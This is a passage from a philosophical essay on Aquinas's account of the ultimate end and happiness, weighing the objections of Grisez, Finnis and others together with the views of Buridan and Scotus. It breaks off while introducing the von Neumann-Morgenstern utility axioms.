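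This explains how friendship can be good in itself and still depend on something greater. It explains less well why Fifi wants friendship. The music lover knows about the concert, but Fifi may never have thought about God. Aquinas could say that friendship depends on God whether or not she knows it. But then God accounts for the goodness she responds to without being anything she has in mind.

### Imperfect beatitude

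Aquinas does not think anyone can be perfectly happy in this life, and Wang sets out his reasons. People are ignorant of many things, want some things they should not, and suffer in their bodies. They want to keep the good they have, but it passes away, as life itself does, so they either fear the loss or grieve because it is certain. They also have to act moment by moment, and even someone absorbed in the truth must stop to sleep. Wang concludes that neither better luck nor a better society could remove these obstacles, because they come from living in time.

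People can have imperfect beatitude, which shares in perfect beatitude but does not fully meet its definition. Aquinas ranks contemplation first within imperfect beatitude because it most resembles the vision of God. A contemplative person is occupied with one thing, the truth, while an active person is busy with many. The contemplative person can also continue for longer, and Aquinas says his activity seems almost continuous if he sleeps in order to return to his studies. He also needs fewer external goods than an active person.

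But he still needs some, along with a healthy body and the company of friends. Aquinas says that a happy person needs friends in this life so that he can do good to them, delight in seeing them do good, and have their help in his own good work. Stenberg argues that a nurse, a plumber or a parent can also be imperfectly happy, since many kinds of genuinely good activity contribute to it. Contemplation can still rank first, because a plumber can be happy even if contemplation would have made him happier.

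### Grisez's objections

Grisez argues that Aquinas is wrong about the ultimate end because people who see God would still have more to desire. One of his five arguments concerns venial sins, the lesser sins that do not turn a person away from God. Another is based on the Catholic practice of asking saints to pray for the living. Nobody can sincerely ask for something without desiring it, so saints who ask God to help people must desire that help. Catholics believe that these saints already see God, and that Jesus also sees God and still intercedes for others.

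A defender could answer that the saints want nothing more *for themselves*, and that after the last judgment they will want nothing more at all. Grisez foresees this reply and thinks it concedes his point, because someone who sees God and now wants a sinner to repent still desires something. Aquinas says that angels' joy over a repentant sinner belongs to an "accidental reward", which can grow until the judgment, but Grisez objects that this does not explain how a perfectly fulfilled angel can desire the repentance in the first place. The defender's best option seems to be the narrower claim that the saints need no other good to be happy and want other people to share the good they have. The defender could then keep God as the only source of the saints' happiness, but would have to give up the claim that they have no unfulfilled desires.

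Aquinas's view of infants who die unbaptized raises a different difficulty. He held that their souls know that God exists and made them for beatitude, but do not know that beatitude consists in seeing him. They are therefore not sad to miss the vision, and they rejoice in their natural goods. But Aquinas also held that anyone who knows that God exists naturally desires to know what God is, so these souls must be content despite having an unfulfilled desire. Grisez concludes that they cannot think of their end as something that leaves nothing to desire, and that they would be sad if they did.

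Aquinas's remarks on hope in Question 4 suggest a reply. He says there that people do not seek something absent that they cannot possibly attain. So the infants might be content without being perfectly happy, because the vision is beyond them. This explains why they don't strive for it, though it is less clear why they would not regret lacking it. A defender might instead deny that such a state is possible. Grisez notes that many Catholics now expect these infants to reach heaven, but he adds that the mere possibility of the state would refute Aquinas, so the defender would have to rule it out altogether.

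Grisez also considers children who grow up without hearing of the God of the Bible. Aquinas held that a child who reaches the age of reason must turn toward his true end or commit a mortal sin. In the 1960s, the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council taught that people who do not know God through no fault of their own can be saved. Grisez infers that such people can rightly take as their ultimate end a life shaped by what they believe to be good. He denies that they are implicitly aiming at God, because people, like hunters, can aim only at what they see or think they see. This is a strong objection to saying that everyone who lives well *intends* God alone. It does not show that anything other than God would satisfy them, which is the question Aquinas addresses in his argument about created goods.

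The last objection is the most direct because it uses Aquinas's own account of the body and friends. Grisez argues that if beatitude is perfect fulfilment, nothing can add to its well-being. He adds that Christians hope to rise from the dead as well as to see God, so they desire both, and neither is a means to the other. Grisez also cites the *Compendium of Theology*, where Aquinas argues that the vision of God does not fully satisfy human desire until the body rises.

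Aquinas's distinction between extent and intensity is meant to address this difficulty. *Keeping the Vision* (2010), an article on how souls could be happy without their bodies, calls the distinction crucial and unfortunately little known among philosophers and theologians outside the Thomist tradition. Aquinas says that the soul's desire is entirely at rest with respect to the thing desired, because the soul has God and needs nothing else. But the desire is not wholly at rest with respect to the one who desires, because the soul does not yet have God in every way it would like. It wants its enjoyment to overflow into its body.

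This answers the charge of contradiction if "perfect" means that the soul needs no second object. It fits less well with the argument against created goods, where Aquinas says that an ultimate end cannot leave anything to be desired. He also says that a soul more perfect in its nature performs its activity more perfectly, which sounds like a gain in the vision itself. The texts thus give good support for the claim that beatitude is found in God alone, but less for the claim that seeing God ends all desire, at least before the resurrection.

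Like Grisez, Pruss (2022) favours the view that the blessed keep growing, but he thinks they grow in the vision of God itself and that this growth is compatible with rest. A person can rest by reading a good book even though she learns more with every page, and she need not be unhappy that more pages remain. People could therefore rest in God alone and still have more to gain. Aquinas could not accept this view without giving up the premise that perfect happiness leaves nothing to desire, which he used to exclude every created good as the ultimate end.

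## The inclusive reading: one end made up of many goods

On the inclusive reading, the ultimate end is a whole made up of many goods, such as God together with friendship, health and knowledge, and a person wants each part for its own sake. Aquinas's premise that perfect happiness leaves nothing to desire rules out any created good taken alone as the ultimate end, but it less clearly rules out a whole that includes God.

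Aquinas allows for ends with this structure in Article 5 of *Man's Ultimate End*. He considers the objection that a person can have several ultimate ends because, as Augustine reported, some people named four: pleasure, tranquillity, virtue and the primary blessings of nature, such as health. Aquinas replies that these people took the four together as a single complete good. He also denies only that someone can have many ultimate ends "that are not ordered toward one another", which leaves room for several goods that belong together.

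But in this reply Aquinas is explaining other people's beliefs, which he does not share. In Question 2 he rejects pleasure, health and virtue one by one, and his argument that created goods are limited would also apply to all four together. So a composite good can be someone's ultimate end, but it may not be the true one.

A reply in Article 6 comes closer to his own view. The objection is that people pursue the theoretical sciences for their own sake, although no science is the ultimate end. Aquinas answers that a person desires such knowledge as a good of his own, and that the complete good includes it. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem for its own sake would then want it as part of her complete good, as Ackrill's golfer wants to putt as part of the game. But Aquinas may mean only that the complete good includes mathematics without having it as a separate part, since on the dominant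 reading God already contains whatever is good in mathematics. Both replies are compatible with an inclusive end but don't require one.

### Many basic goods in one nature

Finnis looks beyond these two replies to Aquinas's wider account of human goods, and argues that the ultimate end must be complex. He begins with Aquinas's claim that the moral virtues have several ends. People grasp these ends through a natural disposition that Aquinas calls *synderesis*, and express them in the first principles of natural law. Finnis calls the corresponding goods "basic" because none gets its goodness from another. They include life, friendship and knowing the truth about God.

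Each basic good can end a chain of reasons. According to Finnis, none of them is so high that the others are merely means to it, or that a person could rightly attack another for its sake. He adds that Aquinas ranks goods differently from different points of view. Aquinas generally puts the intellect first, but he considers the moral virtues nobler in relation to action, and he says that people can misuse intellectual virtues but not moral ones.

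Finnis uses his question about a fully satisfactory life to show that no basic good is complete by itself. He then turns to Aquinas's claim, in the commentary on Aristotle's *Ethics*, that human beings have one ultimate end because their nature is a unity. Finnis agrees, but asks how we know what that nature is. Aquinas holds that we know a nature through its capacities, the capacities through the acts they make possible, and the acts through their objects. Those objects are mostly the basic goods, and there are several of them. So human nature is what Finnis calls "a unity in complexity", and an end that fulfils it must be complex in the same way.

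Finnis's main example is friendship. When Fifi visits her sick friend, she wants him to do well for his own sake. He wants the same for her, so she has a reason to look after herself for his sake as well as her own. Each cares about the other's good, but their goods remain distinct. Finnis concludes that fully realizing a nature capable of friendship requires realizing more than one good.

A defender of the dominant reading could grant that people have all these capacities but reply that the others serve the intellect, so whatever fulfils the intellect fulfils the person. Much then depends on whether people who saw God would still have reason to want friendship for its own sake. Finnis thinks they would, because God freely created a world of goods distinct from himself. He also cites a passage where Aquinas says that love extending only to God is imperfect, and inferior to loving a neighbour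 for God's sake.

Finnis thinks that to see God would be to see him as the one who personally causes every created good, and so to understand for the first time the point of those goods. He thinks people are wrong to imagine the vision of God as gazing at a very beautiful scene. If Fifi saw God, she would understand better than ever what is good about her friend, and she could love him more fully. For Finnis, then, the vision is central to human fulfilment but is not all of it.

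### Complete fulfilment as an ideal

Finnis calls the complete human good "integral human fulfilment". Grisez recalls that he, Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle defined it in 1987 as an ideal in which all persons live together in complete harmony and realize all the basic goods as far as possible. This ideal is much wider than the comprehensive plan Hardie described, because it includes everyone's good and not only the planner's.

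Finnis uses "goal" to mean an objective that someone can attain. Integral human fulfilment is not a practicable goal in this life, because no series of choices could bring it about. Fifi cannot bring it about even for herself, since she can't spend the same weekend in Rome and at her friend's bedside, and she will eventually lose her health. In *Sulla felicità in Aristotele*, an essay on happiness in Aristotle, De Dominicis (2008) says that if happiness were the sum of all goods, lacking even the smallest would make a person unhappy. He therefore considers only a moderate version of the inclusive view, on which happiness is an ordered plan of life with room for different virtues and activities.

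Finnis keeps the unlimited whole but does not ask anyone to achieve it. As an ideal, it gives content to the first principle of morality, and people can judge their choices by it. They can achieve the imperfect beatitude that Aquinas describes. The phrase "imperfect beatitude" looks like a contradiction, since beatitude is complete by definition. Finnis defends it by starting from Aquinas's remark that imperfect beatitude consists in the exercise of virtue. He pictures a person whose life has some place for every basic good, and who suppresses none of them and does not arbitrarily favour or despise any. She would still have more to desire, but she could decide how to pursue friendship or knowledge by considering its place in such a life. Imperfect beatitude would therefore guide her choices much as perfect beatitude would if she could achieve it.

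Finnis holds that only faith can give people grounds to hope that God will make the ideal real. He compares this prospect to an orchestra's prospect of playing a symphony really well after years of study. The musicians use in the performance what they learned in practice. He denies that the realized ideal would be a reward unconnected to the way people had lived, like a beach holiday after long hours of work.

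### A kingdom that keeps growing

Grisez earlier treated integral human fulfilment as an ideal. Good people *wish* for it, and the wish shapes their will, but they do not intend to bring it about. But in 2008 he argued that this was not enough, and that people can and should intend a concrete end, "integral communal fulfilment", which consists of divine good and the flourishing of created persons in all their fundamental goods. For human beings, he lists these goods as life and health, skilful work and play, knowledge and the experience of beauty, marriage and parenthood, and harmony with God, with other people and within oneself. Christians know this end more specifically as God's kingdom, a community of divine, human and other created persons.

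One difficulty is that nobody can promote every good in every person. Grisez answers that choosing something as a contribution to a whole is enough to intend the whole. When members of a family living in harsh conditions depend on one another to survive, each can intend the whole family's survival while doing only a small part of what it requires. Similarly, people who work to eradicate an infectious disease can intend the health of everyone in the world.

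It is less clear why everyone has to intend such a large whole. Grisez argues that the first principles of practical reasoning direct people toward everybody's good alike, because they identify health and knowledge as good without reference to whose they are. But someone could agree that health is good for whoever has it and still think he has a special reason to care about his own. Grisez adds that people need one another, and that spouses have a happy marriage only if each also wants it to be good for the other's sake. This is a good reason to care about the people one lives with, but a weaker reason to include strangers. Grisez would also include angels, and even intelligent extraterrestrials if people could ever cooperate with them or harm them.

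Grisez also changes what it means for an end to be ultimate. Only God is absolutely perfect, he says, so creatures cannot hope for unlimited fulfilment. Other animals can be fulfilled only in ways that their nature and surroundings fix in advance, but human beings keep developing new ways to be fulfilled. So they can take something as their ultimate end without expecting it to leave them with nothing more to desire. A couple can want a good marriage in this way, without thinking that it will someday be impossible to improve.

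Grisez still gives the vision of God a place in the kingdom. He regards it as a gift that fulfils people's harmony with God, but he expects them to enjoy every other human good as well. The Second Vatican Council taught that people will find again in the kingdom the good fruits of what they did on earth. Since each person will have done different things, Grisez thinks each will share in the kingdom in a unique way. He expects the blessed to go on desiring and acting for ever, like guests at a wedding feast that keeps growing more joyful.

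### Interpretation and correction

Finnis and Grisez agree that the ultimate end contains many goods, but they disagree about whether Aquinas thought so. Finnis says Aquinas is best understood as holding that any ultimate good for human beings must involve many goods, although Aquinas often obscures this conclusion. Finnis takes Aquinas's statements that beatitude lies in God alone as shorthand, meaning that God is a person's whole good in the sense that he is a fully adequate object of love and the cause of all other goods. Grisez takes the same statements at face value and argues that they are wrong.

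Finnis can point to passages where Aquinas gives the body and friends a place in heaven and says that the virtues of justice and practical reasonableness will continue there, although faith and hope will not. Aquinas also says that the blessed will keep all the proper grounds for loving people that they had in this life. Finnis infers that they must have many goods to love in due measure. He thinks Aquinas in effect concedes that full beatitude contains more than one good when he speaks of beatitude that is "perfect in all respects" and includes the body.

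This goes further than the passages do. Aquinas expects the blessed to have many goods, but he counts the body and friends only toward the well-being of beatitude, not its essence. De Dominicis notes that Aristotle similarly separates the parts of happiness from the conditions people need for it. A good may therefore accompany happiness, or even be necessary for it, without being part of it. In Question 2 Aquinas also argues at length that no created good can be the ultimate end, so it is hard to read his conclusion as shorthand, and Grisez seems right about what he held.

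Finnis openly corrects Aquinas in places. He says the vocabulary Aquinas took from Aristotle has no distinction between an ideal and a goal, or between a mere instrument and a means that is part of the good it serves. He also rejects Aquinas's main reason for putting contemplation first in this life, which is that it anticipates the vision of God. If perfect beatitude also includes friendship and justice, people who practise these now anticipate it too. Grisez makes a larger correction by giving up the premise that an ultimate end must fulfil a person completely.

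### Order among the goods

Aquinas's view at least gives people a way to order their goods, since God comes first and other things are good by sharing in his goodness. A list of basic goods, like Hardie's inclusive plan, leaves their relative weight open. The philosopher Vernon Bourke, whom Finnis quotes, objected in 1982 that a theory with eight basic goods was "diametrically opposed" to Aquinas's teaching that there is one ultimate good. He complained that Finnis had not connected the goods on his list with any ultimate good.

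Finnis answers that one of the basic goods, practical reasonableness, puts the others in order. It is the good of choosing and living intelligently, and it takes its standards from the ideal of integral fulfilment. A person exercises it in how she pursues all the goods, by giving each some place in her life and being fair to other people, rather than by ranking them from highest to lowest. These standards exclude the life of Aquinas's glutton and that of a scholar who despises friendship.

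They may not settle how Fifi should spend her weekend. If her friend is dying and has nobody else, it would be unreasonable for her to go to Rome. If he has a cold and a house full of visitors, she could reasonably do either. Finnis accepts this, and sees no reason to think that only one way of combining the basic goods is appropriate, or that people can measure the worth of every combination.

Grisez adds a more personal way to order these goods. Each person has particular abilities and opportunities, and can ask which of the good things open to her she is called to do. Miriam married for the sake of God's kingdom, so she owes time to her family's meals that she doesn't owe to many equally good projects. But this order comes from a commitment Miriam made, and someone else could rightly have made a different one. An inclusive end can therefore rule out some lives and still let people order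 the same goods differently.

### Happiness by composition

Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher at the University of Paris, found a more definite order within a composite end. According to the introduction to his *Questions on Book X of the Ethics* (2000), he spent his whole career as a Master of Arts and never became a theologian. His questions on Aristotle's *Ethics*, possibly his last work, break off in Book X, the last book.

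Tsujiuchi (2026), in *人間の幸福の在り処* ("Where Human Happiness Is Found"), explains that Buridan distinguished two senses of what is best for a human being. The best "by composition" is the whole made up of everything that makes a person better in soul and body, with enough external goods to act without hindrance. The best "by resolution" is the best part of this whole, which for Buridan is the contemplation of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan* likewise reports that he thought happiness ultimately consists in an act of the intellect, the perfect apprehension of God.

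The two senses correspond roughly to the inclusive and dominant ends that Hardie later distinguished, and Buridan connects them. As Tsujiuchi explains his view, a person has to nourish his body before he can perceive well, perceive before he can act wisely, and act wisely before he can contemplate. Love of God then follows from contemplation. Even the best part therefore depends on the others. This order of dependence doesn't fully answer Hardie, because a scholar who knows that he must eat in order to think still has to decide how much time to spend eating.

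Tsujiuchi concludes that, for Buridan, contemplation alone fulfils only one part of a person. A human being is a composite of soul and body, so human happiness requires every part to be in its best state. People can achieve this in this life, but a soul in heaven has to wait for its body before the *human being* is happy. Aquinas thinks the soul can exist on its own and so can be perfectly happy before the resurrection. But Finnis cites a remark from Aquinas's commentary on First Corinthians, *anima mea non est ego*, "my soul is not I". If that is true, a person's soul could be perfectly happy without the person being happy at all. Aquinas answers a similar objection by saying that a human being is happy in respect of his intellect, which survives the body. Grisez thinks this answer misses the point, because the soul that survives is only a remnant of the person.

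## The formal reading, and whether a person can pursue two ultimate ends

The dominant and inclusive readings disagree about what the ultimate end contains. On the formal reading, the one end everyone seeks is happiness in general, whatever a person takes it to consist in, so the glutton and the saint have the same ultimate end and differ only about what will make them happy.

Some scholars read Aristotle in a similar way. Finnis reports that the philosopher Troels Engberg-Pedersen takes *eudaimonia* to be only the concept of a satisfactory life in the first book of the *Ethics*. Such a life would satisfy all desires and give every choice its point, but Aristotle does not yet decide whether it consists of one activity or several.

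### Happiness in general

Grisez described four kinds of people who seem to pursue two ultimate ends at once, and MacDonald replied by proposing the formal reading of Aquinas. According to Grisez, MacDonald thought these cases irrelevant. A man who lives for both power and pleasure has two concrete aims, but MacDonald took Aquinas to be discussing the "formal character" of the ultimate end, which both aims share. He distinguished the concept of the ultimate end from its realization, and concluded from this that all human agents desire a single ultimate end.

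It is hard to see what could refute this claim, because any pursuit that a critic describes will count as someone's way of seeking happiness. (Critics similarly charge that a utility function can fit any behaviour and is therefore empty.)

Grisez answered from the text of Article 5, where Aquinas concludes that nobody can tend toward "two things" as though each were his perfect good. Grisez takes these to be two realities in which someone might look for perfect good, such as riches and pleasure. "Two things" would be an odd way to refer to the concept of perfect good, since there is only one such concept. Grisez also points to Aquinas's examples, the gluttons whose god is their belly and the people who named four goods as their end. If Aquinas had meant only that everyone seeks happiness in general, he would not have needed to reply that the people in the second example took the four as one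 complete good.

At the end of his main answer in Article 5, Aquinas says that just as all human beings by nature have one ultimate end, each person's will settles on one. This comparison would have little point if each person's end were simply the one everybody shares.

Aquinas's view that a mortal sinner exchanges God for a different ultimate end creates another difficulty for MacDonald. The sinner wants happiness in general both before and after the sin, so the end he exchanges must be more concrete. Grisez accepts MacDonald's interpretation of Article 7, where Aquinas says that everyone shares one end in general. But Aquinas also held that each person has only one concrete end at a time, and Grisez meant his four cases to refute that claim.

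### Four people who seem to have two ends

*On the Ultimate End of Human Beings*, a history of Grisez's writings on the subject, traces the exchange to a symposium lecture he gave at the University of Notre Dame in April 2001. In the published version, *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* (2001), Grisez begins with Joe, an eleven-year-old who loves God and hopes to go to heaven. Joe also plays baseball with his friends "for fun". He has never thought about baseball and heaven together, so heaven is not his reason for playing. Grisez concludes that during a game Joe has at least two ultimate ends, since he is actually pursuing play while heaven remains his habitual end.

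Aquinas says that play serves the player's own good, which belongs to his complete good. Grisez thinks this answer might be satisfactory if the complete good were a whole with many parts, because baseball could then be one of them. But Aquinas holds that Joe's true end is God, and Joe has never connected baseball with God.

The second case is a politician who ultimately cares only about sexual pleasure and high office. He hides his affairs because he knows they endanger his career. When they come to light, he reluctantly gives them up to stay in power. Until then, Grisez says, he wanted both power and pleasure for their own sakes.

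The third is Susan, a devout young woman who agrees to marry a man before she learns that he is not free to marry. She considers leaving him or giving up her faith. Instead she marries him in a civil ceremony and continues to practise her faith as far as she can, hoping she will one day repent. She commits herself by a single choice both to a relationship she believes is gravely sinful and to the faith that condemns it.

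The fourth is a believer who deliberately commits a venial, or lesser, sin. Grisez argues that God cannot be anyone's reason for sinning, so this believer must have another ultimate end besides God.

W. H. Marshner, who also replied to Grisez in 2001, tried to answer all four cases by distinguishing two senses of "ultimate purpose". As Grisez reports, Marshner compared them to two senses of "healthy": an animal is healthy because it has health, and a diet is healthy because it produces health. In the first sense, an ultimate purpose is a set of goods that a person would find complete. In the second, it is an arrangement that he expects to produce those goods, such as getting rich or getting to heaven. Marshner held that nobody can have two complete sets at once, but that a person can pursue several arrangements.

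Grisez replied that Aquinas makes no such distinction. The nearest one in Aquinas is between a thing, such as money, and having it. But a miser intends both in one act, so they cannot be the objects of two separate intentions. This is a good objection to Marshner's reading of Aquinas, but Marshner's distinction could still be true of people. The politician might have one idea of a complete life and two ways of pursuing it, though nothing in Grisez's description suggests that he has such an idea.

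By 2008 other participants in the symposium had convinced Grisez that Aquinas could explain the first three cases, and he had given them up. Each person could take a set of ends as one ultimate end. The politician's set would include power, pleasure and perhaps other things, and Susan's would include God and her relationship. Joe's would include God and his innocent interests, because he mistakenly but blamelessly supposes that God alone would not satisfy him completely. Murray, in a thesis on Grisez's moral theory, notes that Grisez here acknowledges more clearly than before that a set of goods can be someone's ultimate end.

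Grisez may have conceded too much. Joe has never asked himself whether God alone would satisfy him, so this explanation attributes to him an opinion he may not have. The people who named four goods thought the four made up one complete good, but Grisez's politician need not think this about power and pleasure. If several ends form a set merely because one person wants them all, nobody could have two ultimate ends, however unrelated his aims were. Treating power and pleasure as a set also doesn't explain why the politician kept power and gave up pleasure when he could not have both.

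### The ultimate end of a venial sin

Aquinas cannot explain venial sin in the same way. He holds that a believer who commits a venial sin still has God alone as his ultimate end, so that end cannot be a set made up of God and whatever the believer wants in sinning.

In *Mortal Sin and Venial Sin*, Question 88 of the same half of the *Summa*, Aquinas compares sins to diseases. A mortal sin destroys a person's ordering to his ultimate end, and only God can then repair it. A venial sin involves a disorder about the means and leaves that ordering in place, so the person can still use it to correct himself. He likens this to reasoning, where someone who draws a wrong conclusion can go back to his principles, but someone who is wrong about the principles has nothing to go back to. His examples of venial sins include idle conversation and too much laughter.

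Aquinas considers an objection based on Augustine's distinction between using a thing and enjoying it. To use something is to refer it to the good that makes people happy, while to enjoy it is to cling to it as an end. A sinner who only uses a thing seems to do nothing wrong, and one who enjoys it has made it his end and sinned mortally, so venial sin seems impossible. Aquinas replies that the venial sinner uses the thing, because he refers it to God "not by an act but by a habit". The habit is charity, the love of God, which a venial sin does not destroy.

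Grisez tests this answer by returning to Miriam, who shops and cooks for her family because she once decided to live for God's kingdom. Her twin sister, Aarona, has a botched abortion and needs emergency surgery. Aarona tells Miriam the truth but gives their mother a false explanation. Their mother is suspicious and asks Miriam, who delays but, when pressed, says that she does not know what is going on with Aarona. Miriam thinks God will not be pleased with the lie, but that it is only a venial sin.

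Miriam lies to keep her mother from being upset. If her mother were upset, she would talk to Aarona, who would be angry with Miriam for telling. Miriam wants to protect her good relationship with her sister Aarona, and according to Grisez, her chain of reasons ends there. It cannot continue to God's kingdom, as it did when she went shopping, because nobody can promote God's goodness by sinning. In this choice, he says, she wants the relationship not only as good in itself but as good *by* itself.

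Miriam does not think about God when she shops. She does think about him when she lies, but he is not her reason for lying. Her habitual love of God therefore explains her shopping in a way it does not explain her lie.

### Whether a habit can explain an act against it

Theologians have finer terms for this difference. An intention is *actual* if the person has it in mind as she acts, and *virtual* if she formed it earlier and it still directs what she does. It is *merely habitual* if it remains a standing disposition but does not direct the act. De Letter (1953), in *Venial Sin and Its Final Goal*, points out that Aquinas sometimes says "habitual" where later writers would say "virtual", but argues that he does not do so when he discusses venial sin. In these terms, Miriam goes shopping with a virtual intention of reaching the kingdom, and lies with a merely habitual one. De Letter holds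 that a merely habitual love of God has no influence on the act, so knowing that Miriam has this love does not help us identify what she lied for.

Peter Ryan, a Jesuit theologian, had made a closely related point in 2001, in *Must the Acting Person Have a Single Ultimate End?* Grisez credits him with carefully stating the principle that if a person has a single ultimate end, it must be the real reason for everything she does. Ryan used the principle against the most plausible attempts to find an ultimate end for venial sins. By this principle, Miriam's love of God would have to be her reason for lying, and it isn't enough that she loves him while she lies or goes on loving him afterwards.

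In an early work that De Letter discusses, Aquinas compares the venial sinner to a traveller who stays too long at a stop on the way but does not leave the road. The comparison helps show how a person can keep an end while doing something that does not serve it. If the traveller stopped because he needed rest for the journey, his destination explains why he stopped, but not why he stayed after he had rested. He needs another reason for staying, such as good company.

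Miriam's love of God does affect what she does. She tells herself that the sin is only venial, which suggests that she would not have lied if she had thought it mortal. A habitual aim can therefore explain why someone goes no further than she does. But here it limits what Miriam will do for her sister, whereas Aquinas claimed in Article 6 that the ultimate end is what makes every lesser good attractive.

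Di Blasi, another critic from the symposium, defended Aquinas in *Ultimate End, Human Freedom, and Beatitude* (2001). In a passage that Grisez quotes, he says that people who commit venial sins never think, even for a second, that God is not their ultimate end. Their search for happiness becomes disordered, but they still love God more than themselves. Grisez answers that he never denied this. He had argued that such people also have a second ultimate end, and Di Blasi assumes that they do not.

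Grisez also considers the reply that Miriam has no separate good to intend, because her relationship with Aarona could not exist or have any value apart from God. He accepts that the relationship depends on God in this way. But people can aim at something without seeing what its value depends on, so he concludes that Miriam has a second ultimate end that is partly an illusion.

De Letter's own solution is that a venial sin has no ultimate end. He calls it "only half a human act", which stops at something that is really a means. This would explain how Miriam can lie without either serving God or replacing him. But Grisez objected in *Christian Moral Principles* (1983) that this contradicts Aquinas's theory of action, according to which nobody can will anything without an ultimate end. De Letter's solution also fits Miriam poorly, since she thinks about the lie, hesitates, and chooses it for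 a series of reasons.

The formal reading offers the easier answer that Miriam lies for the sake of happiness in general. De Letter rejects a version of this answer because it is also true of someone who commits a mortal sin, since both sinners want something because it seems good to them. Aquinas distinguishes mortal from venial sin by what each does to a person's ultimate end, and an end that everybody always has cannot distinguish them.

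Whether Miriam has two ultimate ends depends on what "ultimate" means. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez calls an end ultimate in a given situation if a person seeks it for its own sake and not for something further. Miriam's relationship with her sister fits this definition, which is close to MacDonald's idea of a weak ultimate end. But she doesn't expect the relationship to satisfy all her desires, so it is not a second complete good, which Aquinas rules out in Article 5. Her lie is a better objection to Article 6, where he says that a person wills everything for the sake of one end. To answer it, Aquinas would have to connect the lie to God in a way that gives her a reason for lying, and the habit of charity does not do this.

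### Whether only rational agents have one end

A defender could reply that Aquinas's claim holds only for fully rational agents. None of Grisez's four people would then be a counterexample, because Joe is a child, the politician and Susan have conflicting aims, and Miriam does what she believes is wrong. Horner argued that fully rational action requires a single end. MacDonald concluded in 2001 that all human agents have a common end, but that end was only happiness in general.

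Aquinas's examples make it hard to attribute the restriction to him. He uses gluttons to show that a person has one ultimate end, though he does not regard them as models of reason. His argument that a series of ends must stop also applies to anyone who acts deliberately. A defender who restricts the claim must still show that reason requires a single end rather than merely allowing one.

Grisez thinks people have to bring their ends together, and many never do. In *Christian Moral Principles* he says that the basic goods form a single ideal for someone only if he accepts one view of the world and lives by it consistently. In 2001 he suggested that Aquinas overlooked this because of his unusual life. Aquinas's family placed him in the abbey of Monte Cassino before he was six, and he probably organized his life around God from his earliest choices. He brought up no children, and he probably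 did little pastoral work that would have shown him how loosely other people's aims fit together. This speculation about why Aquinas made a mistake is not evidence that he made one.

The disagreement affects what help Joe needs. If everything he does already serves one end, he has no separate ends to reconcile. Grisez thinks Joe needs someone to teach him how baseball could belong to the life God wants for him, and criticizes Aquinas for giving believers too little guidance of this kind. Although Grisez denies that everyone actually lives for a single end, he agrees with Aquinas that there is something everyone *should* take as their sole ultimate end.

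### Duns Scotus on advantage and justice

Grisez's four people have failed to bring their ends together. John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan philosopher and theologian of the generation after Aquinas, thought that the will itself has two basic inclinations. In 1277 the bishop of Paris had condemned 219 propositions, most of them from Aristotle and his commentators but some from Aquinas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later thinkers were especially concerned to protect human freedom, and many of them rejected Aquinas's account of it.

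Scotus took the two inclinations from the earlier theologian Anselm, who had drawn on Augustine. The affection for advantage (*affectio commodi*) is the will's natural tendency toward the agent's own perfection. The affection for justice (*affectio iustitiae*) is its tendency to love things according to their goodness, not simply as means to the agent's happiness or parts of it. Reason can therefore present an act to the will in two ways, as good for the agent or as right.

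Suppose Fifi has promised to visit her sick friend on the weekend when she could go to Rome. In Scotus's terms, her affection for advantage draws her to Rome, and her affection for justice draws her to her friend. Scotus says justice should act as a "checkrein" on the pursuit of happiness. It would keep Fifi from going to Rome without making her stop wanting to go. Horner, by contrast, would order a person's ends within a single end.

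But Fifi may not restrain herself. Scotus holds that her will remains free to follow either inclination after her reason has judged what is right. He uses this freedom to explain how angels could sin by pursuing their own happiness over what justice required. Miriam's lie could be explained similarly. She knows that she should not lie, but she wants to keep her sister's affection and does not let justice restrain that desire. On this explanation, she need not be lying for God's sake or expecting the relationship to satisfy her completely.

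Scotus also gives happiness less power over the will than Aquinas does. He agrees that nobody can reject happiness as such, but he thinks a person can refrain from willing it. Aquinas holds that someone who sees God necessarily loves him. Scotus thinks that even seeing God would not compel the will, because he holds that a person does not freely will anything she wills necessarily.

The two inclinations do not have to lead to two ultimate ends. A person could love God both as the source of her own happiness and as good in himself, and Scotus thinks the inclinations come together in the final union with God. So he can agree with Aquinas about where people should look for their ultimate end. But he disagrees with the premise that whatever a person wants attracts her as part of her own good or as leading to it. The formal reading depends on that premise as much as the dominant reading does.

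MacDonald could reply that keeping promises is part of living well, so Fifi seeks happiness in general even at the hospital. Aquinas would agree that she loses nothing important by doing right, because he sees no conflict between a person's obligations and her fulfilment. Scotus can accept that keeping the promise makes her a better person, but he thinks she can keep it because it is right, whether or not it makes her happier. If "happiness" covers this motive too, then saying that she acts for the sake of happiness no longer explains why she went.

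## The argument that a coherent agent maximizes one utility function

A decision theorist would record only that Fifi preferred visiting her sick friend in the hospital to going to Rome, whether she went for the sake of happiness or because she had promised to. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, one utility function represents all of them, whatever the agent's motives. Writers on AI have since argued that an agent that violates the axioms will lose things it values, and that advanced AI will therefore come to satisfy them.

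### The theorem and its four axioms

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result. X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means she considers X at least as desirable as Y. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
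2. Transitivity: her preferences line up in a single order. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z, she would give up Y for a good enough chance of X, but not if the risk of Z were too high. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
4. Independence: her preference between two lotteries stays the same if each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

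According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

The axioms justify measuring utilities by lotteries, as in the example of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose Fifi enters a prize draw in which the best prize is a weekend in Rome (utility 1) and the worst result is a weekend at home (utility 0). If she finds a weekend in Naples exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of Rome and a 40 per cent chance of home, Naples has utility 0.6. The axioms guarantee that each prize has exactly one such percentage. Without continuity there might be none, because she might refuse to give up Naples for any lottery that carried a risk of staying at home, however small.

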